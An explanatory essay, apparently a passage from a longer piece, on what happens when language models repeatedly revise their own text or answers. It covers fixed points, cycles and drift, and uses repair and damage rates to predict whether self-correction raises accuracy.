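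OpenAI introduced a seed setting in 2023 and promised "(mostly) consistent outputs" in its now-archived guide *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter*. A user in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Cohere still offers a seed and promises in *Predictable Outputs* that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed.

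### Reproducible does not mean idempotent

Removing rerun variation makes a result reproducible, but it doesn't make a revision request idempotent. With batch-invariant kernels, the model that kept swapping "begin" and "start" would still have swapped them, but more consistently across reruns.

### A test with three arms

To separate the effect of a revision request from rerun variation, a tester can run three sets of trials, or arms, with the same model and settings:

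1. In the rerun arm, send the original prompt several times.
2. In the revision arm, choose one draft and send it several times with the revision request.
3. In the copy arm, send the same draft several times with the instruction "return this text unchanged".

Every trial should start a new conversation, so that no history builds up. Alternating between the arms is best, because server load and even the model version can change during the test. The revision arm has to use the same draft every time, or differences between drafts would get mixed up with differences between revisions.

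The copy arm detects changes that don't come from the request to improve, such as the model's copying errors, altered quotation marks, an added "Here is the text", or blank lines stripped out by the tester's own software. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's second run without batching was a similar check. If anything had changed in that run, they couldn't have attributed the flips to batching.

In an invented example, a model writes solutions to 50 mathematics problems, and the tester keeps one solution to each as the draft. Forty drafts have the right answer and 10 have a wrong one. The tester runs each arm ten times per problem, which gives 500 outputs per arm.

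| Arm | Mean edit distance from the draft | Mean edit distance between outputs for the same problem | Output wrong where the draft was right | Output right where the draft was wrong | Right overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rerun | 0.55 | 0.55 | 40 of 400 (10%) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80% |
| Revision | 0.24 | 0.15 | 20 of 400 (5%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 82% |
| Copy | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0 of 400 | 0 of 100 | 80% |

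Drafts in the copy arm barely change, so the request to revise accounts for nearly all of the 0.24 distance between a draft and its revision. If each trial had changed a different part of the draft, two revisions would be about 0.48 apart, the sum of their distances from the draft. They are only 0.15 apart, so the model makes many of the same changes each time. With greedy decoding on a deterministic server, the distance between revisions would drop to zero, but the model could still change the draft just as much.

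In the rerun arm, the model writes each solution from scratch without seeing the draft, so the arm's 0.55 shows how far apart two independent solutions are. The revision arm's 0.24 is much smaller, so the model seems to have edited the drafts instead of starting again. Subtracting 0.55 from 0.24 would be a mistake, because the model does a different task in each arm.

The revision request repairs 30% of the wrong answers and damages 5% of the right ones. Asking the original question again gives the right answer to those same wrongly answered problems 40% of the time. Without the rerun arm, the tester might mistakenly conclude that asking for a revision is a good way to fix wrong answers. The revision arm comes out slightly ahead overall only because it damages fewer right answers. One would expect something like this from Kumaran and colleagues' result, since a visible draft tends to keep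 an answer from changing, whether it is right or wrong.

Even the overall gain is uncertain. With one revision per draft, the expected result is 41 right answers instead of 40, but chance would typically move that number by about two. Over all ten trials, the gain is 10 answers out of 500, with a standard error of about 6. More trials would reduce the uncertainty for these 50 problems, but finding out whether the result holds for others requires testing more problems.

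This comparison measures what one pass does to a first draft. To test idempotence, the tester should use an output of the revision arm as the new fixed draft and run the revision and copy arms again. If the revision arm changes the text and the copy arm doesn't, the request is not idempotent.

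## What happens to a text when the same request is repeated

When researchers repeatedly feed a model's output back to it with the same revision request, they have seen the text stop changing, cycle through earlier versions, or keep changing into new ones. The outcome seems to depend mostly on the type of revision requested and how the model picks its tokens.

### Texts that settle

The experiment by Wu and colleagues is the clearest case of settling. GPT-5.5 revised 50 abstracts from ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, ten times each. On each pass, the model received the paper's title, the latest version of the abstract and the same prompt. The researchers ran the loop at the default temperature as well as in the temperature 0 runs described earlier. They also tried 15 abstracts from 2020, before language models became common writing aids.

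| | 2025 abstracts, default temperature | 2025 abstracts, temperature 0 | 2020 abstracts, temperature 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Came back exactly unchanged at least once | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Approximately settled | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean passes to first exact fixed point | 4.66 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| Mean passes to approximate settling | 2.42 | 1.38 | 1.67 |
| Unchanged on the tenth pass | 56% | 92% | 80% |
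| Mean edit distance on the tenth pass | 0.0055 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 |

At the default temperature, 94% of the abstracts came back unchanged on at least one pass, but only 56% did so on the tenth. Above temperature 0, a text that comes back unchanged once may still change on a later pass.

The average size of the edits fell quickly. At the default temperature, Wu and colleagues fitted the curve

Δₜ ≈ 0.0585 · exp(−0.923t) + 0.0070,

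where Δₜ is the edit distance between version t and version t + 1. This gives about 0.066 for the first pass, 0.030 for the second, 0.016 for the third and 0.008 for the sixth. The part above 0.0070 shrinks by about 60% with each pass. The 0.0070 itself is a floor, equal to roughly ten characters per pass in a 1,500-character abstract. The fit is close (R² = 0.99), but a curve with three adjustable numbers will often fit ten falling averages well, and the researchers don't present it as a law. They use it to argue for stopping once the edits stay small.

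The set-up also made the text more likely to stop changing. The researchers told the model not to add information, remove anything important or change the meaning of any statement, and to keep sentences that were already optimal and avoid needless synonyms. They also switched reasoning off, so the model had little opportunity to rethink the text before rewriting it. Even the first pass changed only about 6% of the average abstract. This is good evidence about light copy-editing, but the results might be quite different if a model were asked to "make this better" for an essay.

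Code also tends to settle, though less completely. In *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) had GPT-5.1 revise 230 Java files five times each at temperature 0, using the request "Refactor this code for improved readability" (refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does). The files came from a public collection of textbook algorithms meant to follow good practice, yet the first pass left only 45% of lines unchanged. The next four passes left 76%, 86%, 89% and 92% unchanged. Most of the restructuring came early, as the model split the code into smaller methods, going from about three per file to about six. The edits were small by the fifth pass, but few files can have reached a fixed point if 8% of lines were still changing on average.

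### Texts that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, each time starting from the previous output. Each version tended to resemble the one from two rounds before, even though a sentence has a huge number of possible paraphrases. In one example, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased a sentence about the filibuster, a delaying tactic in the US Senate. In round 7 the filibuster "serves as a safeguard to prevent" a majority from "dominating" the minority. In round 8 it "acts as a protection to stop" the majority from "overpowering" the minority. Round 9 returned to the wording of round 7, except that it kept the word "simple", which round 8 had put before "majority".

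The researchers measure this with a periodicity score,

τ = 1 − average of d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂),

where Tᵢ is the text after round i, d is the edit distance divided by length, and the average runs from round 3 to the last round. A score of 1 means that every version is identical to the one two rounds earlier. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so the score can't distinguish a cycle from a fixed point. To do that, one has to compare every version with every other. When Wang and colleagues did so, the even-numbered versions resembled each other and so did the odd-numbered ones, while neighboring versions differed more.

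The scores on English sentences included 0.60 for Llama-3-70B, 0.71 for Mistral-7B, 0.72 for Llama-3-8B, 0.81 for GPT-4o, 0.83 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. These are old models, and Wang and colleagues tested no reasoning models.

They also tried other tasks on whole paragraphs. Paraphrasing scored 0.80, simplifying 0.83 and polishing 0.86. Translating into Chinese and back scored 0.87, and switching between informal and formal style scored 0.65, but those two tasks have a built-in two-step pattern because they alternate between opposite instructions. Polishing is the closest to an ordinary request for improvement, but its high score may partly reflect paragraphs that barely changed.

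One explanation for the two-step cycle is that a paraphrase has to differ from its input, but the previous wording is always a valid paraphrase of the current one. If a model is much more likely to produce two particular wordings than any others, it will probably alternate between them. Wang and colleagues tested a version of this idea by also showing the model the previous paraphrase, so that the new text had to differ from both. The cycle then had three steps, as the explanation predicts.

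The cycles were hard to break:

- Choosing at random among four differently worded prompts in each round left the cycle in place.
- So did rotating among four models, which suggests that the models favor similar wordings.
- Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made the versions differ more, but the alternation persisted. Still higher temperatures produced nonsense.
- A longer prompt that demanded varied vocabulary and sentence structure lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67. Even then, versions two rounds apart differed by only 0.33 on average, whereas a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68.
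- Altering 5% of the text after each round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 when the alterations were synonyms, and to 0.62 when they were swapped words.

The way the researchers selected each output probably strengthened the cycles. In each round, they generated ten candidates and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. This is closer to greedy decoding than ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6 would be. Keeping a random candidate instead reduced the periodicity.

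Peitek and colleagues found a related pattern with a prompt that emphasized the names of variables and methods. The model kept renaming them, and renames still affected about 20% of lines in the later passes. With the general prompt, the average over all passes was 5%. When the prompt emphasized comments instead, the original files settled. The researchers suggest that the model moves among several plausible names because its input doesn't record which ones it has already tried. The bug-fixing loops described earlier also had no record of past edits, and they produced cycles too.

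### Texts that keep changing

Geng and colleagues ran the rephrasing loop for 50 rounds on 450 sentences from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at temperature 0.7 in four models. With greedy decoding, a text usually reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds, as in the earlier prologue example. Sampling produced many more distinct sentences.

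The same prologue sentence also shows how much the model matters. With sampling on, Qwen2.5-7B was still switching between "begin" and "start" at round 50. Llama-3.1-8B gradually expanded the sentence. By round 2 the prologue "sets the scene", and by round 10 it also "lays the groundwork" for later events. At round 50, the original five words had become 36, including a claim that the prologue offers "essential background information", which is not in the original sentence. The prompt asked the model to preserve the meaning, and each step looks harmless next to the one before.

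Fifty rounds might be too few for a sampled text to settle, so Geng and colleagues extended the test to 500 rounds with GPT-4o-mini. Depending on the source of the text, runs averaged 24–31 distinct sentences after 50 rounds and 104–163 after 500. In the last 50 rounds, 66–76% of runs still produced at least one sentence new to that run, and only 5–11% were down to three or fewer distinct sentences.

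These runs kept returning to a core of about ten sentences, even as they produced new ones. When the researchers estimated the transition probabilities from the first half of each run, the resulting chain spent roughly 62–74% of its time in that core.

Longer texts are less likely to repeat word for word. When Geng and colleagues rephrased whole paragraphs with sampling, a paragraph rarely came back word for word within 50 rounds, although individual sentences often did. The sentence "Hooray for best friends!" appeared 50 times in 50 rounds. This is expected because a paragraph repeats only when all its sentences repeat at the same time.

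### Why there need not be a single resting place

By the contraction mapping theorem, a standard result in mathematics, repeated revision would bring every text closer and closer to a single version if each pass reduced the distance between any two texts by at least a fixed proportion. That version would be the only fixed point, meaning the only text that another pass leaves unchanged.

*Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that conditions of this kind can't be verified for a language model rewriting text. For Qwen's prologue sentences, the condition fails, because each pass turns either sentence into the other and so leaves the distance between them at 0.20. The condition would also be undesirable, since repeated passes would turn an essay about tax and an essay about whales into the same final text.

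Geng and colleagues use the theory of Markov chains to describe what can happen instead. A recurrent class is a set of texts that the chain never leaves once it has entered, and within which it can always get from any text to any other. A fixed point is a recurrent class with one member. A chain can have many such classes. Here is an invented example with four texts:

- A always comes back unchanged.
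- B always becomes C, and C always becomes B.
- D becomes A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7.

A run that starts from D ends at A 30% of the time and otherwise ends in the cycle between B and C. A run that starts from A never reaches B. So the final result depends on the starting text and, for D, on chance. Within the cycle, even the probability of being at each text doesn't settle, because a run that starts from B is certain to be at B after 100 passes and at C after 101.

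One general result does hold. Let X and Y be two probability distributions over texts, and let P be the table of transition probabilities. Then

D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. Another pass can't make two starting points easier to tell apart. But it need not make them harder to tell apart either. In the example, a run that starts from A and a run that starts from B stay completely distinguishable forever.

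If a model samples from all tokens, any text could in principle turn into any other of the allowed length, because the formula that converts scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. The texts would then have a single long-run distribution, but reaching it could take far longer than anyone would run the loop. Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens. Geng and colleagues, for example, sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 90% of the probability. Their runs had not settled into stable long-run frequencies even after 500 rounds.

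Peitek and colleagues tested whether different starting points lead to similar results. They made two altered copies of each Java file, one with meaningless names and comments and one with no comments, and ran the general readability prompt on all three versions. They conclude that the versions converge toward a shared form. Based on the numbers alone, I would make a weaker claim, because the similarity between the original and the comment-free copy fell from 0.98 to about 0.87.

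The score for the original and the meaningless copy only moved from 0.85 to 0.87, so two versions that started almost alike ended further apart. The score is rough because it covers only the lines that differ, but it suggests that the files came to share general features, such as the number of methods, rather than the same text.

### Why the findings are compatible

| Study | Request | How the model picked its output | Typical result |
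| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wu and colleagues | Improve an abstract, but avoid needless changes | Temperature 0 or default | Fixed point, or very small edits |
| Peitek and colleagues | Make code more readable | Temperature 0 | Small edits; repeated renaming if the prompt stresses names |
| Wang and colleagues | Paraphrase | Likeliest of ten candidates | Two-step cycle |
| Geng and colleagues | Rephrase | Greedy | Fixed point or short cycle |
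| Geng and colleagues | Rephrase | Sampling | Often new sentences, mixed with old ones |

Only some of these requests allow the model to leave the text unchanged. The prompt of Wu and colleagues allows it to return an abstract as it is, but a model asked to paraphrase a sentence has to change it. Kaplanski similarly notes that repeated paraphrasing may bring texts closer in meaning, while repeated negation may move them further apart.

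With greedy decoding, a sequence of revisions that returns to an earlier text usually keeps repeating the same texts, but with sampling, the model can revise that text differently the next time.

The studies also measure change differently. Geng and colleagues count a sentence as different if a pass replaces a single word, while Wu and colleagues could still count a long abstract as approximately settled after the same change. The studies used different models and texts too, so comparing them doesn't show how much each factor contributes.

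### What a settled text shows

When a text stops changing, the model has reached wording that it is more likely to copy than to edit under that request, which reveals the model's preference. Other evidence suggests that models pull texts toward their preferences. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared human and model revisions of the same essays. The human revisions shifted the meaning slightly in various directions, while revisions by three models shifted it further and in a common direction. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) describes a similar result with images. Hintze and colleagues had models repeatedly turn text into images and images back into text, and all 700 runs ended at one of 12 dominant visual motifs.

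The version a model prefers may also be better. Wu and colleagues had another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, compare the original, first revision and tenth revision of ten abstracts from the temperature 0 runs. It chose the tenth revision every time. On a five-point scale, its average score rose from 4.0 to 4.7 and then 5.0 for clarity, and from 3.9 to 4.2 and then 5.0 for conciseness. It gave all versions full marks for technical fidelity. But ten abstracts is a small sample, no human experts checked the results, and the two models may favor similar writing. The gains between the first and tenth revisions also look large given how little the text usually changed after the second.

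A wrong answer can also be a fixed point. DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash in 144 runs covering arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection, with ten passes each at temperature 0.7. In half of the runs, the model received only its previous output and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. The average edit distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two passes to 0.087 in passes six and seven, with falls of 84% for Claude, 59% for GPT-4o-mini and 37% for Gemini. Although the edits shrank, accuracy on arithmetic and code, where answers can be checked, stayed flat or declined slightly.

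In the other condition, the model received one outside check at the third pass, such as a calculation or a verified fact. The average edit distance then rose from 0.148 on the second pass to 0.190 on the fourth, an increase of 28%. New information can therefore lead the model to make larger changes to a text that had been settling, but this doesn't show that the answers improved, because almost any new material in the input would tend to change the output.

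DeVilling concludes that self-correction without outside information faces a structural limit, but this goes beyond the evidence, which comes from three small, long-outdated models. The arithmetic experiments described earlier showed that a model can sometimes correct itself by doing more calculation, even without new information. DeVilling's experiment does establish that shrinking edits are a poor sign of a correct answer. The levelling-off in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* also suggests this, and there even a single revision sometimes lost information about the correct answer.

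The Java files also became more stable without becoming more correct. Peitek and colleagues ran 59,489 unit tests, small automatic checks of what code does, on the versions of 154 files. The share that succeeded fell slightly with each pass, by less than one percentage point. The failures typically involved edge cases such as empty input, and a reader could easily miss them in code that looked tidier than before.

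## When another pass makes answers more accurate, and when less

A text can settle on a wrong answer, so we need a separate calculation to tell whether another pass will raise accuracy. When answers are either right or wrong, this calculation requires only the starting accuracy, the repair rate r and the damage rate d.

### What the two rates predict

Suppose a share A of the answers is right before a pass. The pass corrects a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share d of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

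(1 − A)r − Ad.

The pass helps only if this is positive, which means that

r/d > A/(1 − A).

The right-hand side is the ratio of right to wrong answers, which rises steeply with accuracy. For another pass to raise accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 3 times the damage rate at 75% accuracy and more than 19 times at 95% (Reitich, 2026, *Correction and Corruption*). At 95%, no repair rate can make up for a damage rate above 1/19, or about 5.3%, because correcting every wrong answer would add only five percentage points.

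If a request corrects 10% of wrong answers (r = 10%) and breaks 2% of right ones (d = 2%), whether it helps depends on how many answers were right to begin with. If 90% were right, a pass corrects 1% of all answers and breaks 1.8%, so accuracy falls to 89.2%. If 70% were right, it corrects 3% and breaks 1.4%, so accuracy rises to 71.6%.

If the rates stay the same on every pass, accuracy moves toward the level at which repairs and damage cancel out:

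L = r/(r + d).

After t passes, accuracy is

Aₜ = L + (1 − r − d)ᵗ × (A₀ − L),

where A₀ is the starting accuracy. In the example, L is 83.3%, and each pass closes 12% of the remaining gap.

| Starting accuracy | After 1 pass | After 5 passes | After 10 passes | Long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 89.2% | 86.9% | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| 70% | 71.6% | 76.3% | 79.6% | 83.3% |

The long-run accuracy doesn't depend on the starting accuracy. It is below 50% whenever the damage rate exceeds the repair rate, as it did in most of the bug-fixing runs described earlier. It is 100% if a pass never breaks a right answer and has some chance of correcting each wrong one.

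Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy levels off. In the example, accuracy levels off at 83.3%, but each pass still turns about 1.7% of all answers from right to wrong and another 1.7% from wrong to right. A flat accuracy curve is therefore no evidence that a request is idempotent.

In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, a chemistry model got 28.7% of its first answers right at the first of three training stages. When neutrally asked to review its answers, it changed 5.7% of the right ones to wrong and corrected 1.3% of the wrong ones. The formula predicts that accuracy would fall to 28.0%, which matches the measured result. Accuracy also fell by about half a percentage point at each of the two later stages. A low starting accuracy makes it easier for another pass to help, because there are more wrong answers to correct. At the first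 stage, the repair rate needed to be only 0.4 times the damage rate to keep accuracy from falling, but it was 0.23 times.

### Where the assumptions fail

For a single pass, the formula is true by definition. Using it to predict later passes requires assuming that the rates stay constant and that the result of each pass depends only on whether the current answer is right, not on what came before.

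The repair rate can fall from one pass to the next because some errors are easier to correct than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 20 wrong answers. Ten are slips that each pass has a 40% chance of correcting, and ten come from missing knowledge and never get corrected. If no right answers become wrong, the first pass corrects 4 of 20 on average, a repair rate of 20%. The second corrects 2.4 of the remaining 16, or 15%, and the third about 11%. Ten answers will never be right, although a constant 20% repair rate would eventually correct all 20. Tran's trivia experiment showed a similar pattern, with requests after the first correcting almost nothing.

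The rates also depend on the questions and on everything in the prompt, so a model's repair rate means little unless both are specified. In one of Reitich's experiments, a model revised 357 programs that already passed their tests and broke 28 of them. When the prompt also included helper material from another model, it broke 100. In another experiment, Reitich measured rates on arithmetic problems of mixed difficulty and used them to predict accuracy on a different mix. Rates pooled across difficulty levels could give poor predictions, while separate rates for each level did better on average.

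The no-memory assumption fails in an ordinary chat, where a second "are you sure?" may have a different effect from the first.

### Tests of the prediction

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, tested the prediction on eight models and eight datasets. The models included GPT-4 Turbo, Qwen-Max and several small open models, and the datasets covered mathematics, code, general knowledge and following instructions. They measured the two rates on one pass and calculated the whole accuracy curve from them. The calculated curves closely matched the measured accuracy over five rounds of asking the question again.

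They also varied the starting accuracy by planting right and wrong answers. Llama3-8B reached the same final accuracy whether it started at 0%, 100% or in between. This is a stronger test than the match between the curves, because few other explanations would predict it. They call the long-run accuracy the "upper bound", which is misleading because a model that starts above it falls to it. Llama3-8B, for which 1 − r − d was smaller, also settled faster than Qwen2.5-7B, which fits the formula.

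However, the design made the prediction easier to satisfy. Yang and colleagues gave the model only its latest answer on each pass, with no record of earlier ones. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether differences between questions would make the rates drift. They report that the rates stayed nearly constant, but they show evidence for this only from Llama3-8B.

He, Ramachandran and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in continuing conversations, reported in *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models*. They asked a multiple-choice question, then repeated "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine more turns without adding any information. They estimated the two rates from 80% of the questions and used them to predict accuracy on the rest. With "Think again" on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, the predictions for the tenth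 turn were off by 0.4 percentage points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

Estimated long-run accuracy was below first-turn accuracy in nearly all cases. On MathQA, the average drop across the three prompts was 6.6 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 12 points for Gemini. When the researchers simply repeated the question to Gemini nine times, accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 2.8 points, so the follow-up prompts must have caused most of the loss.

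The long-run figures are rough extrapolations. When Gemini was asked "Are you sure?", its accuracy was 41.4% on the first turn and never fell below 36.4% in ten turns, although its estimated long-run level was 25.8%. When GPT-4.1-nano was told "You are wrong", its accuracy dipped to 19.1%, below its estimated long-run level of 21.8%. Under the formula, this can happen only if a pass changes so many answers that accuracy overshoots the long-run level, but sampling error could also explain the dip.

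The wording of the follow-up prompt had a large effect on long-run accuracy. In a version of the experiment that also rephrased the question each time, Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimated long-run accuracy on MathQA was about 13 points below its first-turn accuracy when the prompt was "Think again" and about 35 points below when it was "You are wrong".

On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, however, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained roughly two points. He and colleagues suggest that the model was switching at random between guesses. The formula shows how this could raise accuracy. A model that guesses afresh among five options has a repair rate of 20% and a damage rate of 80%, so its accuracy tends to 20% wherever it starts. A model that starts below chance can therefore gain from another pass even if it can't find errors.

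Liu and Meng's *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (April 2026) includes the most recent models in these tests. It tested seven models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. Repeated self-correction raised accuracy by 3.4 points for o3-mini and 0.6 points for Claude Opus 4.6, and didn't change it for o4-mini. The other four, including GPT-5, lost accuracy; they were the models with damage rates above about 0.5%.

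That threshold probably depends on how accurate the models already were. With a repair rate of 10%, the formula gives a break-even damage rate of 0.53% at 95% accuracy and 4.3% at 70% accuracy. So on harder questions, a model could break a much larger share of its right answers and still become more accurate overall.

Liu and Meng also tried a prompt that had the model verify its answer first. This cut GPT-4o-mini's damage rate from 2% to zero and turned a loss of 6.2 points into a gain of 0.2. (The loss must have built up over several passes, since a damage rate of 2% can't lower accuracy by more than two points in one pass.) The prompt had almost no effect on models whose damage rates were already low. GPT-4o-mini's recovery is good evidence that damage caused its loss, but the model barely gained anything, so it still wasn't correcting many wrong answers. Liu and Meng conclude that a prompt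 can prevent harm, while real gains need a higher repair rate, which probably has to come from training.

### The hope that checking is easier than answering

People often find it easier to recognize a good solution than to come up with one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. If the same were true of language models, a model could review its own answers, keep the right ones and redo the wrong ones, so its repair rate would be high and its damage rate low. Early self-correction experiments seemed to support this, with large gains on reasoning tests.

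Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that several reported gains from self-correction depended on the answer key. The earlier experimenters had used the key to decide when to stop, so the model revised an answer only if it was wrong. Huang's team repeated the procedure with and without the key on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

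| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the answer key | One round without the key | Two rounds without the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% | 80.0% |

Using the answer key to decide when the model tries again guarantees a damage rate of zero, because the model never revises a correct answer. On a multiple-choice test, even a model that picked a random option on each retry would improve under these rules.

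Reitich used GPT-4's totals on GSM8K to work out how many answers self-correction could have corrected or made wrong. Of 200 answers, 191 were right at first and 183 were right after one round of self-correction without the answer key. That round could have corrected anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong answers, while making between 8 and 17 right answers wrong. With the key, no right answer could become wrong, so the rise to 195 right answers means that exactly four wrong answers were corrected. Published accuracy figures alone often can't show whether a model failed to correct its errors or corrected them and made other answers wrong.

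Huang, Chen and colleagues attribute the losses to the models' inability to judge whether their own reasoning is correct. They tried three wordings of the request for feedback on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, and accuracy fell with all of them, though by different amounts. On GSM8K, Llama-2's accuracy dropped from 62.0% to 43.5% after one round when it was asked to report serious problems, but only to 58.0% when it was asked to verify the answer and explain. Liu and Meng's verify-first result fits this pattern.

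The same paper raises two other objections to the early results. First, some initial prompts explained the task poorly, so the answer improved because the revision request explained it better. On CommonGen-Hard, a constrained writing task, Self-Refine had raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. With a fuller initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. Second, the extra computation used for revision might improve answers more if used another way. In a related method, copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, and nine responses per question gave 83.0% accuracy on GSM8K. Taking the majority answer from nine independent attempts gave 88.2%.

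A later survey by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reached a similar conclusion. It found no convincing evidence of successful self-correction when the feedback came only from prompting the model to review its own answers, except on tasks unusually suited to self-correction.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, tested more directly whether checking answers is easier for a model than producing them. They had a model answer each question several times and scored one answer picked at random to measure how well it generates. Then they showed the model all its answers, asked it to choose the best, and scored its choice. If checking were easier, the chosen answers should be better than the random ones. In 54 of 56 comparisons across four kinds of task, they were not significantly better.

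A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, and this test can show only a small one, because choosing can't beat a random pick when the candidate answers are all right or all wrong. Jiang and colleagues also noticed that the strongest models they tested, such as GPT-4-turbo and Llama-3-70B, chose slightly better than at random on nearly every task. Their results support the claim that models of that generation weren't reliably better at choosing, but also suggest that the ability was growing.

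More recent evidence fits that trend. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain had GPT-5.4-mini attempt 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, eight times each. At least one attempt was right on 54.7% of the problems, and the model picked a right one on 41.9%. Jain stresses this gap of almost 13 points, which was larger for the stronger of the two models tested. But the model also recovered 36% of the possible gain from choosing, which implies that a single attempt was right about 35% of the time and that choosing raised accuracy by about seven points.

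A model that is good at choosing among eight attempts may still be bad at revising a single draft, because it has nothing to compare the draft with unless it solves the problem again.

### What changes with models trained to reason

Much of what reasoning models write before they answer is checking. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, searched the outputs of 21 models for phrases such as "let me check" and "that's wrong". The phrases appeared in 96% of outputs from Qwen3 models and 73% of those from DeepSeek-R1 models, but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 families.

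They then measured how much each model could gain by checking its own answers and keeping only those it accepted. For Qwen3 and DeepSeek the gain was minimal. The researchers suspect that these models already do the useful checking before they answer, so a second round adds little. That is plausible, but the data also fit another explanation. Models that were better at solving problems accepted their own wrong answers more often. A model that produces a faulty line of reasoning may well accept the same reasoning when it checks the answer.

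Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, followed models through training and found that as the models got better at solving problems, they didn't get correspondingly better at checking their own solutions, even on the same task.

Another pass is also less likely to help when a model is already accurate. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) points out that when a reasoning model already answers most questions correctly, a small damage rate can cancel a much larger repair rate. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, a benchmark study by Tie et al., found that reasoning models gained little from added self-correction, which took a long time. However, its example of a reasoning model is DeepSeek-V3, which isn't usually classed as one.

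Still, reasoning training alone doesn't determine whether another pass helps. In Liu and Meng's tests, o3-mini gained the most accuracy and GPT-5 lost accuracy, though both are reasoning models. Tsui also found that reasoning models had almost no blind spot for planted errors, which suggests that they can correct a mistake when there is one to find. Any remaining gains from another pass are probably small on easy tests and depend more on the task.

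### Which questions benefit

The clearest gains for recent models come from tasks where a wrong answer is easy to recognize. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models one pass at temperature 0, with no outside feedback. One task, SAT, was to find true or false values for variables that satisfy a logical formula. Even when the values are very hard to find, they can be checked by substituting them into the formula. The researchers also used BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, split into open and multiple-choice questions.

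The repair and damage rates below come from the paper's counts of answers that changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

| Task | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Repair rate | Damage rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAT | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% |
| SAT | DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% |
| SAT | Gemini 3 Pro | 97.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
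| BBEH, open | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
| BBEH, open | DeepSeek V3.1 | 35.3% | 47.0% | 22% | 7% |
| BBEH, open | Gemini 3 Pro | 80.9% | 82.3% | 9% | 0.5% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0% | 42.8% | 11% | 8% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | Gemini 3 Pro | 84.0% | 85.1% | 25% | 3% |

On SAT, the models corrected most of their errors and changed almost no right answers to wrong ones. On open BBEH questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 made nearly a quarter of its right answers wrong, but still gained three points because most of its original answers had been wrong. This comparison is limited because SAT is only one task and the models wrote a separate critique only on BBEH. But within BBEH, Stav and colleagues had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each sub-task, and sub-tasks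 with higher ratings tended to gain more from revision (a correlation of 0.65). Recommending a film, which rated low for both checking and reasoning, was among the sub-tasks with little or no gain. Lu, Teehan and colleagues also found the largest gains from checking in mathematics and logic.

A more thorough check can make answers in mathematics much more accurate. *BiVerify* (2026) describes a procedure that switches between checking a solution forward and backward, depending on what the last check found. Accuracy rose from 45.6% to 65.7%. 261 wrong answers ended up right and 22 right answers ended up wrong, which implies that the whole procedure repaired about 40% of the wrong answers and damaged about 4% of the right ones. Another 27 answers became right at some point but then went wrong again.

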